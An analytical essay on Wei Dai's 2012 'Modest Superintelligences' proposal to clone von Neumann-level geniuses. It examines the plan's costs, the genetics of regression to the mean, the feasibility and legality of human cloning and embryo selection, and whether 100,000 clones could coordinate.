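# Wei Dai's "Modest Superintelligences": cloned geniuses as a route to superintelligence

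## What did Wei Dai propose, and why?

A modest superintelligence is a hypothetical entity that is powerful enough to control the long-term future but that people could build without a rapidly self-improving machine. Wei Dai introduced the term on 22 March 2012 in *Modest Superintelligences*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. His first example was a national programme to clone people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, raise them to work together, and have them develop whatever technology comes next.

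Dai is a cryptographer who wrote the Crypto++ software library. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a design for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper cites. He has posted on LessWrong since 2009, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* credits him with updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice in which an agent settles on a policy in advance instead of revising it with each observation.

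In the 2012 debate Dai was joining, "the Singularity" meant the transition to a world shaped by greater-than-human intelligence. Many expected it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and ability climbs very fast. A Friendly AI was a superintelligent AI that reliably serves human values, and an unfriendly AI was one that does not. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, planned to form a team to build a Friendly AI.

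Another possible route was whole brain emulation, or uploading, which would copy an existing mind instead of writing software from scratch. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes a machine that would scan a brain, decode the relevant circuits and generate a simulation that matches the original function for function, with a real or virtual body attached. Sandberg called this far outside current capabilities, although *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) had already set out a technical roadmap. An emulation is software, so its owner can copy it and, given fast enough hardware, run it faster than a living brain. Dai's later stages depend on both copying and speed.

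### The argument of 2011

Dai had worked out most of his reasons eight months earlier, in the LessWrong post "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" of 13 July 2011. He assumed there that humanity will sooner or later want at least one superintelligence that shares its values, whether people write it from scratch or reach it by improving human minds. Without one, he thought, either an unfriendly superintelligence would eventually appear or civilisation would collapse. He doubted that a world with nothing smarter than present-day humans would stay stable for billions of years. Of the two routes, he leaned towards making people smarter first.

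Dai reasoned that there must be some level of intelligence below which a team has practically no chance of building a Friendly AI, and another below which it cannot build a superintelligent AI of any kind. His impression was that humans have only just reached the level needed to build an unfriendly one, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level were enough for a Friendly one. If it isn't, humanity is probably now able to build the dangerous kind but not the safe kind. He also argued that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI, plotted against the builders' intelligence, should look like an upside-down U, presumably because less intelligent builders produce nothing and very intelligent ones either build a Friendly AI or know to hold off.

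Dai therefore proposed moving some people out of the band before anyone builds the machine. Cloning or embryo selection (choosing among IVF embryos by their genes) could increase the number of people at von Neumann's level, which Dai equated with an IQ of 180 or more. Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant AI work until the children had grown up and could take over the research. Dai mentioned drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation as similar strategies. He added that if an attempt to amplify human intelligence ended in disaster, the resulting future would be more likely to retain some human values than one left by a failed AI project.

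Dai offered all this as intuition, and readers questioned it. One argued that knowledge accumulates, so a species only just clever enough to build windmills might still build space shuttles given enough time. Dai replied that the relevant period was a hundred years at most, since uploads or enhanced humans would probably arrive by then anyway. Another reader expected economic and political pressure to produce an unfriendly AI within a few decades of its becoming possible, too soon for a generation of clever children to help. Dai answered that Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so the people building it would probably be too late as well, whereas the difficulty of making smarter people is independent of the difficulty of AI and might turn out to be lower. This seems right, but it shows only that enhancement may have better odds than building Friendly AI, and those odds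 could still be poor. The plan therefore depends heavily on its other half, slowing AI down.

In the comments under *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, his post of 12 April 2012, Dai suggested some ways one might slow AI progress. One could persuade promising young researchers to choose other careers, make the case to funding agencies, or hire the best researchers to continue their work in secret, without publishing their results. He had turned down offers to co-author papers on his decision theory. He expected only to slow AI progress somewhat, not to stop it, and he admitted that he saw no natural place to draw the line between AI and neighbouring fields such as computer hardware.

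### The argument of 2012

*Modest Superintelligences* addresses a different sceptic. Dai repeats that he doubts the wisdom of trying to build Friendly AI but still wants to influence the Singularity. He notes that some people doubt even this is worth attempting, because they think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. They might reason that without one, no small group will ever be able to decide the outcome, so an organisation that exists to steer it has nothing to do. Dai accepts for the sake of argument that an explosion is unlikely, but denies that this makes trying to influence the Singularity pointless.

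"Modest" refers to the proposal's assumptions, but Dai wants entities powerful enough to take over the universe and prevent existential risks, meaning catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Von Neumann, who died in 1957, had a mind of the required quality. He did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, and Dai refers doubters to the "known for" list on von Neumann's Wikipedia page. Dai proposes making copies of him, or of people like him, in three stages. The last column of the table below multiplies the number of copies by their speed.

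| Stage | Who does the thinking | Copies | Speed | Von Neumann-years of thought per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-0 | Von Neumann himself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MSI-1 | Biological clones, highly educated and indoctrinated from birth to pursue a common goal | 10^5 | 1 | 10^5 |
| MSI-2 | Brain emulations, under institutional controls that only emulation makes possible | 10^10 | 10 | 10^11 |
| MSI-3 | Brain emulations, with more advanced controls and collaboration tools still to be invented | 10^20 | 1,000 | 10^23 |

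The step from clones to the first emulations is a factor of a million, and the next step is a factor of a trillion. Even so, a government would have to decide on and pay for only MSI-1, because the clones' job is to build MSI-2. Dai wrote "or equivalent" beside every stage, so the plan does not depend on von Neumann's DNA. Raw multiplication is generous because it assumes that clones of a genius would be geniuses, despite regression to the mean, and that a hundred thousand of them would coordinate and stay loyal.

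One commenter asked why an organisation rich enough to hire brilliant people today should bother with cloning. Part of Dai's answer was a guess that the 10,000 most intelligent people alive, working on one technical project, would achieve much less than 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person, because the person ranked 10,000th is so much less productive than the person ranked first. As evidence, he noted that very few people have a Wikipedia list nearly as long as von Neumann's. This is weak evidence, because such a list reflects fame and timing as well as ability, and von Neumann worked on computing and game theory when they were new and much in them had not yet been named. Dai said that if he was wrong, he would be happy with an "MSI-0.9" that gathers 10,000 top people and skips the cloning.

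### Why the lead must be large

The rest of his answer, about competition, explains why the plan is so big. Merely hiring good people to work on brain emulation would spur others to do the same, which would probably lead to the economist Robin Hanson's Malthusian scenario. In that scenario emulations are cheap to copy, so people have a reason to keep making copies as long as each one earns more than its hardware and electricity cost. Each new copy competes with existing ones for work, and wages fall until they just cover the cost of running a mind. The population is then enormous and lives at subsistence, much as Malthus expected of human populations that outgrow their food supply.

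A single actor in control could prevent this by limiting the copying, but rivals would find that hard because any that held back would lose ground to the others. The lead the first developer needs therefore depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is, a few months is enough, because the first group to have emulations uses them to improve intelligence, the improvements compound, and its rivals can't catch up. If it is not, a group that finishes six months early is still only about six months ahead a year later, and its rivals have emulations too. Dai assumed for the post that no explosion would happen, so he concluded that winning the race is hardly worthwhile without a wide lead.

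Another commenter thought Dai had conceded too much to the explosion case. Exploiting an explosion safely requires Friendly AI, which may take a great deal of research, so even then the leading group might need a long head start to finish the research before a competitor stumbled on a general AI. If so, the argument for a large lead holds whether or not an explosion is possible, and Dai's plan is relevant to more people than the sceptics he wrote it for.

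The least supported step in the post is Dai's claim that any nation undertaking the MSI-1 project has a "reasonable chance" of gaining an insurmountable lead in whatever technologies drive the Singularity. He doesn't show how he reached this estimate. Clones need twenty years or more to grow up and learn a field, and research elsewhere would continue in the meantime. One commenter doubted that the project would outpace ordinary progress at all. Rivals could also copy the plan, since a programme to raise many thousands of genetically identical children would be very hard to hide. A second country that started five years later would be about five years behind, which is the kind of narrow gap Dai wanted to avoid. He might answer that few governments would be willing to copy the project, but the same reluctance makes it harder to find a country to start it.

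### A lower bound

Dai said that the scheme helps to establish a lower bound on the benefits of an organisation that tries to influence the Singularity; he did not present it as the best available plan. If lobbying for MSI-1 has an expected value *v*, then the value *V* of the organisation's best strategy satisfies *V* ≥ *v*, because the organisation can always choose to lobby for MSI-1. Sceptics who reject the intelligence explosion can therefore no longer argue that *V* must be negligible. Dai concluded that, if nothing better comes along, such an organisation could at least lobby a government to build MSI-1, or influence its design and aims.

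The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends entirely on *v*, because an organisation can already guarantee a value of zero by doing nothing. To improve on zero by a worthwhile amount, Dai needs a large enough combined probability that lobbyists persuade a government, the clones turn out as hoped, they secure the lead, and whoever controls them uses it well. He estimates the cost of producing the clones and gives a "reasonable chance" of securing the lead, but doesn't estimate the rest. People who think the whole long-term future is at stake will get a large *v* even from small probabilities. Such high stakes also enlarge the loss if the winning nation governs badly, so *v* could be negative, in which case the bound would not improve on zero.

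Three weeks later he used the idea in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. He wrote that the real problem is how to build or become a superintelligence that shares our values, and that disputes about intelligence explosions are largely beside the point. Someone who wants to dismiss the problem, he suggested, might instead argue that superintelligence is impossible, "not even a modest one". When a commenter objected that superintelligences might not arise quickly, Dai asked whether that left people powerless to change the default outcome and referred the commenter to the March post. By August he was less sure of his own judgement. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he wrote that he tends to start out too optimistic about a technology and lose hope as he learns the details, and that his support for intelligence amplification and uploading was probably an example.

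### The cost

Dai estimated that MSI-1 would cost about $100 billion, assuming $10 million per clone. The post now gives the number of clones as 10^5, which would cost $1 trillion at that rate. The $100 billion total fits 10,000 clones, the number used by early commenters and by Dai in his replies to them. A later comment refers to 100,000. Both clone counts are worth checking against his comparisons.

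The first comparison was with the Apollo programme. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, an analysis for the US Congress, puts Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars. The smaller version of MSI-1 would cost almost exactly that 2008-dollar figure. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* includes facilities, salaries and overhead, and gives a total of $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars using NASA's index of aerospace prices. The larger version of MSI-1 would cost about ten times as much as Apollo by Stine's figure and more than three times as much by The Planetary Society's, even before adjusting MSI-1's cost for inflation between 2012 and 2025.

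Dai also said that $100 billion was about 0.25% of annual gross world product, but the share was closer to 0.13%. World output in 2012 was $75.9 trillion, according to the World Bank series in *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

| | 10,000 clones | 100,000 clones |
|---|---|---|
| Total at $10 million each | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
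| Share of world output in 2012 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Multiple of Apollo's cost (Stine, 2008 dollars) | 1 | 10 |
| Average per year over twenty years | $5 billion | $50 billion |

$100 billion would be 0.25% of world output only if that output were $40 trillion, a level it passed between 2003 and 2004. The mistake works against Dai's own case, since the smaller project would take about half the share of world output he claimed, and the larger one about five times as much.

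A rich country could afford either total. The money would go on upbringing and education, so the spending would be spread over many years. Over twenty years, the larger version would cost $50 billion annually, or about 0.3% of the 2012 US economy of roughly $16 trillion. Apollo took 0.4% of American output in its peak year, though it stayed near that peak only briefly. The $10 million figure is less certain. Dai gave no breakdown, and when he referred to it in the comments he had in mind the best upbringing and education that money can buy. Multiplying it by the number of clones leaves out the cost of children who turn out unsuited to the work and of the research needed to clone a human being, which nobody in 2012 knew how to do.

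## Would clones of a genius be geniuses, and could they be made?

Dai's table counts every clone as another von Neumann. Most would be less able than he was, because cloning copies a person's genes but not the other things that made the person exceptional. How much less able depends on heritability, the share of the variance in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If the heritability of IQ is 50%, the other half of the variance is associated with everything else, including upbringing, illness and luck. This does not mean that half of any one person's intelligence comes from their genes.

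A one-in-a-billion genius almost certainly had both unusually good genes and unusually good luck. A clone would have the same genes but only ordinary luck, and so would tend to be closer to the average, an effect known as regression to the mean.

### How far the clones would fall back

Suppose the trait is normally distributed, the original is *x* SD above the mean, and clones correlate with the original at *r*. Here *r* is the correlation between identical twins raised in unrelated homes, which roughly equals the heritability. A clone's expected level is then *r·x* SD above the mean, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) SD.

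Nobody knows von Neumann's IQ. Commenters on Dai's post assumed he was one in a billion, which makes *x* = 6. The table applies the two formulas to 100,000 clones. Its numbers are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average clone | +3.0 SD (IQ 145, 1 in 740) | +4.8 SD (IQ 172, 1 in 1.3 million) |
| Expected number at +4 SD or above | 12,400 | 90,900 |
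| Expected number who match the original | 27 | 2,300 |
| Number who match if the shared genes are exactly as good as expected | 1 | 365 |
| Number who match if the genes are 1 SD worse than expected | 0 | 17 |
| Number who match if the genes are 1 SD better than expected | 20 | 3,700 |

The last three rows matter because all the clones share one genotype, and nobody can directly observe how good it is. Von Neumann may have had superb genes and fair luck, or very good genes and superb luck. The spread √(1 − *r*²) combines this uncertainty, which has an SD of √(*r*(1 − *r*)), with the differences among the clones, which have an SD of √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, the typical project would produce about one person who matches the original. The expected number is 27 only because of a small chance that the genotype is far better than estimated, in which case hundreds would match. A government would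 have to raise at least a pilot group to adulthood to learn how good the genotype is. It could reduce the risk by cloning many different people.

The right value of *r* is uncertain. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, give a twin-based heritability of about 50% for general cognitive ability, though estimates rise with age and some authors use 80% for adults. The most direct evidence comes from identical twins who grew up apart, whose IQs correlate at about 0.7, as Thomas Bouchard and colleagues in Minnesota reported in 1990. That correlation would put the average clone at +4.2 SD. One commenter under *Modest Superintelligences* objected that heritability can overstate the effect of genes, because cultural influences also run in families. Lin and colleagues note that twin studies can also understate it, because they count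 some genetic differences between families as effects of the shared home. All these estimates come from people in the ordinary range, so applying them at +6 SD is an extrapolation.

The value of *r* also determines whether Dai was right to prefer clones to the 10,000 most intelligent people alive. If the normal curve holds that far out, those 10,000 people average about +4.9 SD. Clones of a +6 SD original would match that average only if *r* were about 0.8 or higher. At *r* = 0.5, the recruits would be far more intelligent on average than the clones, and Dai's fallback of hiring them ("MSI-0.9") would be the better plan if someone could find them and persuade them to come.

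### The commenters' arithmetic

Donald Hobson raised regression to the mean in the comments. He wrote that if intelligence is 50% genetic and von Neumann was one in a billion, "the clones will be 1 in 500". This is close to the model's 1 in 740. Dai found the point interesting and asked for someone to check it.

One commenter instead estimated that the clones would have 1-in-90,000 ability, reasoning that if genes and environment contribute equally, a person at +6 SD overall will typically be at about +4.24 SD on each. That is correct, but each component has a smaller spread than the whole trait. Another commenter explained that someone with genes at +4.24 SD and an average environment is therefore only at +3 SD overall, and the first commenter agreed.

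Paul, a commenter, got the average right but estimated that about a hundred of the 100,000 clones would exceed von Neumann. That is roughly the number expected if the clones varied as much as the general population. With the correct spread of 0.87 SD, the expected number is 27. Paul added that his figures were underestimates because they ignored uncertainty about the genes, but the 0.87 SD already includes that uncertainty.

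A later reply, more favourable to Dai, pointed out that the calculation treats von Neumann as a random draw from the general population. He may have come from a particularly clever family, in which case his clones would regress towards a higher mean. This is right in principle, but the effect is smaller than it looks, because a son at +6 SD is already evidence of a clever family. If genetic effects simply add up and *r* is 0.5, the model already implies that his parents' genes would put their children at about +1.5 SD on average, so only a family above that level raises the forecast. If the family's genetic average were +2 SD, the average clone would rise from +3.0 to +3.3 SD.

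Dai also asked whether the expensive upbringing he had budgeted for would change the answer. It would help somewhat. At *r* = 0.5, an environment one SD better than average adds about 0.7 SD, or ten IQ points. But a generous budget may not buy that much. Another commenter noted that differences between households explain less of the variation in the ordinary range than influences that siblings don't share. Some of those influences are accidents, which a school can't arrange.

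The mix-up over +4.24 SD recurred in 2021, when Gwern Branwen, who has published long analyses of genetic selection, commented on *Taking Clones Seriously*, a post about whether to investigate cloning for AI safety. He put von Neumann at +5 SD, took IQ as 80% heritable, and concluded that clones would average +4.47 SD and that 12% would match the original. But 4.47 is 5 × √0.8, the original's standing on the genetic component alone. The expected level of a clone is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, and about 5% would match. Branwen also estimated that some 1,200 Americans are at the clones' average level, so a programme producing that many clones would double their number. At +4.0 SD there are about 10,000 such Americans. His broader point still holds, since a clone's 5% chance of matching a +5 SD original is about 170,000 times the rate in the general population.

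### Is IQ the right trait?

Dai wanted people who would do what von Neumann did, not just match his test scores. Branwen called IQ the "consolation prize". He used it because there are good data on its heritability, while hardly anyone knows how eminence is inherited, or even how to measure it. Counting patents, for instance, would rank Einstein below many people whose employers pay them to file. Identical twins are also too rare to turn up often in lists of eminent people, so researchers can't use the usual comparison between twins and siblings.

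Genius seems to run in families, but weakly. If this means that genes have little to do with it, clones would be bright people with unremarkable careers. Branwen favours another explanation, emergenesis, in which a trait depends on a whole combination of genes and not on the sum of their separate effects. Great achievement may need high intelligence together with unusual persistence, curiosity and energy, and some of these may depend on particular combinations of genes. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, which breaks up the combination. If so, genius would be rare even among the children of geniuses, but identical twins and clones would share it.

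Some evidence supports this for personality. Branwen notes that identical twins have quite similar personalities, while the combined additive effects of the common genetic variants that researchers can measure explain very little of the variation in personality. He thinks non-additive effects are unimportant for IQ. Emergenesis is therefore a reason for hope about the part of genius that IQ leaves out, but Branwen says nobody has developed the idea far enough to test it numerically.

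The choice between cloning and ordinary reproduction also depends heavily on emergenesis. A critic of Branwen's argued that the children of two outstanding people are more likely than clones of one to produce rare outcomes, because they vary more. If genetic effects add up and *r* is 0.5, the critic is right when both parents are at +6 SD: about 67 in 100,000 children would reach +6 SD, compared with 27 in 100,000 clones. But with a partner at +4 SD, the number of children falls to about 9. Children are the better choice only if the partner is above roughly +5 SD, and Branwen asked where one would find the female von Neumann. He also remarked that von Neumann's descendants "aren't that impressive", which is a little unfair to his only child, Marina von Neumann Whitman, an economist who served on the US president's Council of Economic Advisers.

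A large rare mutation would have a similar effect, since a clone would carry it. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture*, a paper in eLife, explains that when a new mutation makes someone extreme, their siblings look like the rest of the population because they did not inherit it.

Chance in brain development would count against cloning under any of these theories. A commenter in the 2012 thread pointed out that clones would differ even in their fingerprints and minor blood vessels. Early in development, neurons acquire molecular labels that keep them from connecting to themselves. Genes run this process, but its outcome is largely random. The commenter expected the clones to be bright but doubted that they would be "super geniuses". Twin studies already include such accidents in the non-heritable part of IQ variation, so subtracting them again would count them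 twice. No one knows how much these accidents matter for the more particular abilities that made von Neumann famous.

### Could anyone make the clones?

To clone a mammal, biologists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a donor's body cell, stimulate the egg to divide, and transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. In 2012 one commenter told Dai that even attempts to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos had been disappointing. If the method that produced Dolly the sheep did work in people, each success would come with many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children.

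A year later, in 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University overcame the stem cell obstacle by deriving human embryonic stem cell lines through nuclear transfer. This showed that a cloned human embryo can develop for about a week in a dish, long enough to yield stem cells, but it is little evidence about pregnancy and birth.

The closest evidence on whether humans could be cloned comes from monkeys. In 2018 Zhen Liu, Qiang Sun and colleagues in Shanghai reported the first macaques cloned by nuclear transfer. When they used cells from a fetus, 21 surrogates produced six pregnancies and two healthy babies. When they used cells from adults, as copying a proven genius would require, 42 surrogates produced 22 pregnancies and two babies, both of which soon died. In 2024 a group in China reported a healthy rhesus monkey cloned with a technique that replaces the part of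 the embryo that forms the placenta. The group made 113 embryos and transferred 11 of them to seven surrogates, and one animal survived.

At the better of the 2018 rates, about one healthy baby for every ten surrogates, producing 100,000 clones would take around a million surrogate mothers. Research would presumably improve the rate, but as far as anyone knows, no one has ever cloned a person, and testing the method in humans would mean failed pregnancies and sick children.

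Nuclear transfer could not clone von Neumann himself, because it needs a nucleus with its chromosomes intact. Freezing can preserve one well enough, and in 2008 Japanese researchers cloned mice from bodies that had been frozen for sixteen years. But von Neumann died in 1957, before anyone had a reason to freeze his cells, and DNA in a grave breaks into fragments. In principle one could read the fragments and synthesize the whole genome. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis he began in 2016, Branwen estimated that a full synthetic genome would cost about $1 billion and was likely decades away. The project would therefore need a donor about as exceptional as von Neumann who is still alive or whose cells have been frozen, which Dai's phrase "or equivalent" allows.

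The law is a further obstacle in most of the places that could afford the project:

- **United States:** no federal statute bans reproductive cloning, but the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt and has said that it would not permit one while safety questions remain.
- **United Kingdom:** under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as Parliament amended it in 2008, clinics may implant only embryos that come from eggs and sperm.
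- **China:** since 2021 the criminal law has made it an offence to implant a cloned human embryo, with prison terms in serious cases.
- **Council of Europe:** a protocol of 1998 forbids the states that have ratified it to create a person genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead".

These laws are less of an obstacle to Dai's plan than they would be to a private clinic, because the plan needs a government sponsor, and a government could repeal its own ban. It would have to do so publicly, however.

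### Embryo selection

Embryo selection, which Dai had suggested alongside cloning in 2011, is already on sale. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and computes a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain in IQ points over a random choice of embryo is roughly

gain = *i*(*n*) × *R* × 15/√2

where *n* is the number of embryos and *i*(*n*) is the expected value, in SD, of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal curve (1.54 for ten). *R* is the correlation between the score and IQ, counting only the effects that also show up between siblings. The √2 is there because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population.

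Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known forecast in 2014. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points, which corresponds to a score that captures half of all variation in IQ. The table compares their results with the formula's results for two more recent measurements.

| Choose the best of | Shulman and Bostrom (2014) | Nucleus Genomics' 2026 model | Lin and colleagues' 2025 measurement |
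|---|---|---|---|
| 2 embryos | 4.2 points | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 embryos | 11.5 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 embryos | 18.8 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 embryos | 24.3 | 15.1 | 5.2 |

Lin and colleagues tested an older score, built from a 2018 genetic study, on British twins. In early adulthood, it correlated at 0.30 with general ability among unrelated people, but at only 0.15 when they compared fraternal twins with each other. Much of the score's predictive power therefore comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing among one couple's embryos. Families' social and economic position accounts for a large part of those differences.

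Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo screening, reports much better results. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026), the company's new model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability when tested on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The 14.3-point gap in the company's material is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, so the expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points.

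This exceeds what one critic had thought possible. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay that uses scores and sibling data from 2022, assumed that any score of this kind could explain at most 14% of the variation within families, and estimated that selecting from ten embryos could add at most about six IQ points. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because a short, noisy IQ test makes any predictor look weaker than it is. Nucleus also has a product to sell, and nobody has yet followed the selected children long enough to compare their abilities with the forecasts.

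Regulators and doctors are sceptical. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height and other traits, and the company said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised clinics in December 2025 not to offer polygenic screening as a service. In NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, calls the scores "not yet ready for prime time" and singles out IQ as especially doubtful. Some researchers disagree, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes a divide among scientists. Parents are paying up to $50,000 for screening, plus the cost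 of IVF, and the companies say that dozens of screened babies, perhaps hundreds, have been born.

Ten healthy embryos is also optimistic. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives about five as the usual number, and some of those don't survive storage or don't implant. Using the scores available in 2016, Branwen estimated that these losses reduce the realistic gain to less than one IQ point. In the same analysis, Branwen writes that cloning would give an immediate gain of 3 to 4 SD, while simple embryo selection will never reach 1 SD.

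The difference is largest at the top of the range, where Dai's plan needs people. If 100,000 average couples each chose the best of ten embryos and the company's figure is right, about 22 of the children would reach +4 SD, compared with 3 if the couples had chosen at random. Among 100,000 clones of a +6 SD original, 12,400 would reach that level, even at *r* = 0.5. Exceptional couples would start from a higher level and do better, but selection would still add only about half an SD to their children's expected level.

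## Would 100,000 such people act as one superintelligence, and for whom?

Even if the cloning succeeded and a country had 100,000 adults with von Neumann's abilities, they would have to achieve far more than today's large groups of clever people to count as a superintelligence. A commenter under *Modest Superintelligences* asked why a big enough crowd of educated people isn't one already. If the reason is poor coordination, the commenter added, then Dai had assumed that the hard part was already solved.

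Dai replied that coordination is part of the reason, but that clones of one person with similar upbringings would have similar values and goals and so would coordinate better. He thought the rest of the reason is that almost all of today's educated people are much less intelligent than von Neumann.

A little evidence suggests that clones would cooperate. In 1999 the psychologists Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had twins play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins. But 100,000 people, unlike a pair of twins, need managers, budgets and a way to decide whose idea to pursue.

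Dai relied on the length of von Neumann's "known for" list as evidence of ability. Another commenter offered, as relevant evidence, the lists of things named after the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss, and a historian's estimate that Gauss would have advanced mathematics by fifty years if he had published everything promptly. These support Dai's claim that a few people vastly outproduce their colleagues. But Euler's list, like von Neumann's, also owes something to timing. The world has more than eight times as many people as in Euler's day, yet nobody alive seems to have a list like his. Much basic mathematics was still undiscovered then, and ten thousand Eulers would have found much of it several times over.

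Readers also looked for real groups of the right size. One suggested the Apollo programme and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that over 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to build. The commenter was willing to call such groups weakly superintelligent because they built something no individual could have, even though few of their members were as brilliant as von Neumann and many had other work. Another commenter said much the same of Apple, whose 60,000 employees each brought in about $500,000 of profit a year. Someone else objected to stretching the word "superintelligence" to cover any powerful organisation. These groups fall well short of Dai's definition, since none of them could control the long-term future.

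The collider also shows which work suits a large group. A handful of theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but finding it in 2012 took thousands of people and an enormous machine. Brain emulation looks mostly like the search for the boson, because a project can divide up the scanning, the computing and much of the neuroscience. Working out what a Friendly AI should do looks more like the theorists' work.

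### How well does research divide?

One commenter mentioned "the mythical man-month", the title of a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system. Brooks argued that people and months are not interchangeable, because some tasks must be done in sequence and each new worker needs training and has to communicate with the others. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about five billion for 100,000 clones. In a hierarchy, most pairs don't need to talk, but someone has to decide who needs to know what. Clones might have an advantage, because Brooks thought a good design should come from one mind or from a few that agree closely, and clones with the same training may be as close to that as a large team can get.

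Sequential tasks are a bigger problem for Dai, whose plan relies on enormous numbers of copies. Suppose a fraction *s* of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and the rest divides perfectly among *n* copies of von Neumann who each think *k* times as fast as he did. Amdahl's law, which computer designers use for the same problem with processors, gives

speed-up over one von Neumann = *k* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

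| Sequential share of the work | MSI-1 | MSI-2 | MSI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^5 | 10^11 | 10^23 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If 1% of the work is sequential, MSI-1 finishes a project only about 100 times as fast as von Neumann alone. A group of 10,000 clones would be 99 times as fast, so the other 90,000 would add less than 1% at a cost of $900 billion. Moving to MSI-2 would help only because the emulations think ten times faster; their number would hardly matter. These percentages are illustrative, and a group with many separate projects would lose less. But the formula leaves out communication and experiments that take a fixed time, which would reduce the speedup.

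Rivals face the same limit on speed. A country with 10,000 ordinary experts may already be close to it, and could then go faster only by having better or quicker minds do the sequential steps. Some von Neumanns would help with those steps, but that is a poor reason to want 100,000 of them.

Science as a whole may behave similarly. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Chris Hallquist, quotes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. Yudkowsky argued that there were far more scientists in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, yet the world did not change more. Hallquist agreed that extra time is worth more than extra people, but doubted that the scaling is that bad. Problems may be getting harder, so fields have to keep adding researchers to maintain the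 same pace.

Hallquist's main claim was that people credit too much progress to lone geniuses. Some people think Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which took the more than 100,000 people of the Manhattan Project. Scientists increasingly share Nobel Prizes, and the single-author paper has almost disappeared. Hallquist's claim counts against judging von Neumann by his list of achievements, because others contributed to them. He wrote his book on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and his report on computer design drew on the work of the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. The claim does not count against large projects like MSI-1, but it suggests that the clones would need many colleagues who are good at other things.

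Clones would also tend to make the same mistakes. If each person's error has the same variance and any two errors correlate at *ρ*, averaging the judgements of a very large group is only as accurate as averaging 1/*ρ* independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, the average judgement of a hundred thousand clones would be about as accurate as that of two independent people. Clones of von Neumann, for example, might all have accepted a questionable assumption in his 1932 proof that no theory with hidden variables could reproduce quantum mechanics. The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann criticised the assumption in 1935, but most physicists ignored the problem until John Bell raised it again in the 1960s. Specialising in different fields would help, though clones might still share habits of thought.

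These problems make MSI-0.9, Dai's fallback of hiring 10,000 top people, look better than he suggested. The project could start at once, its members would have more varied ideas, and the people it hired could not work for a rival. One commenter thought that even ordinary geniuses would achieve more without having to worry about grants, office politics or their children's college fees. Another pointed out that promotion, recognition and money also motivate many researchers, so some might slack off. The recruits would also already have their own careers and opinions, and they could resign.

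### Would the clones be loyal?

Dai expected to avoid this problem by raising the clones to share a goal. One commenter thought doing so very reliably was more far-fetched than enhancing intelligence. Someone asked whether it had to be very reliable, and suggested it might be enough to give the children Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, at a young age. Another reader warned about rebellious young men.

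Governments and churches have tried to indoctrinate children for centuries, with mixed results, and very clever children are presumably harder to convince of a bad argument. The clones would also be so similar that if one found a good reason to abandon the project, the same reason would probably persuade many of the others. A commenter proposed raising more children than the project needed and letting the unsuitable ones do something else. This would deal with open reluctance but would not detect anyone hiding it.

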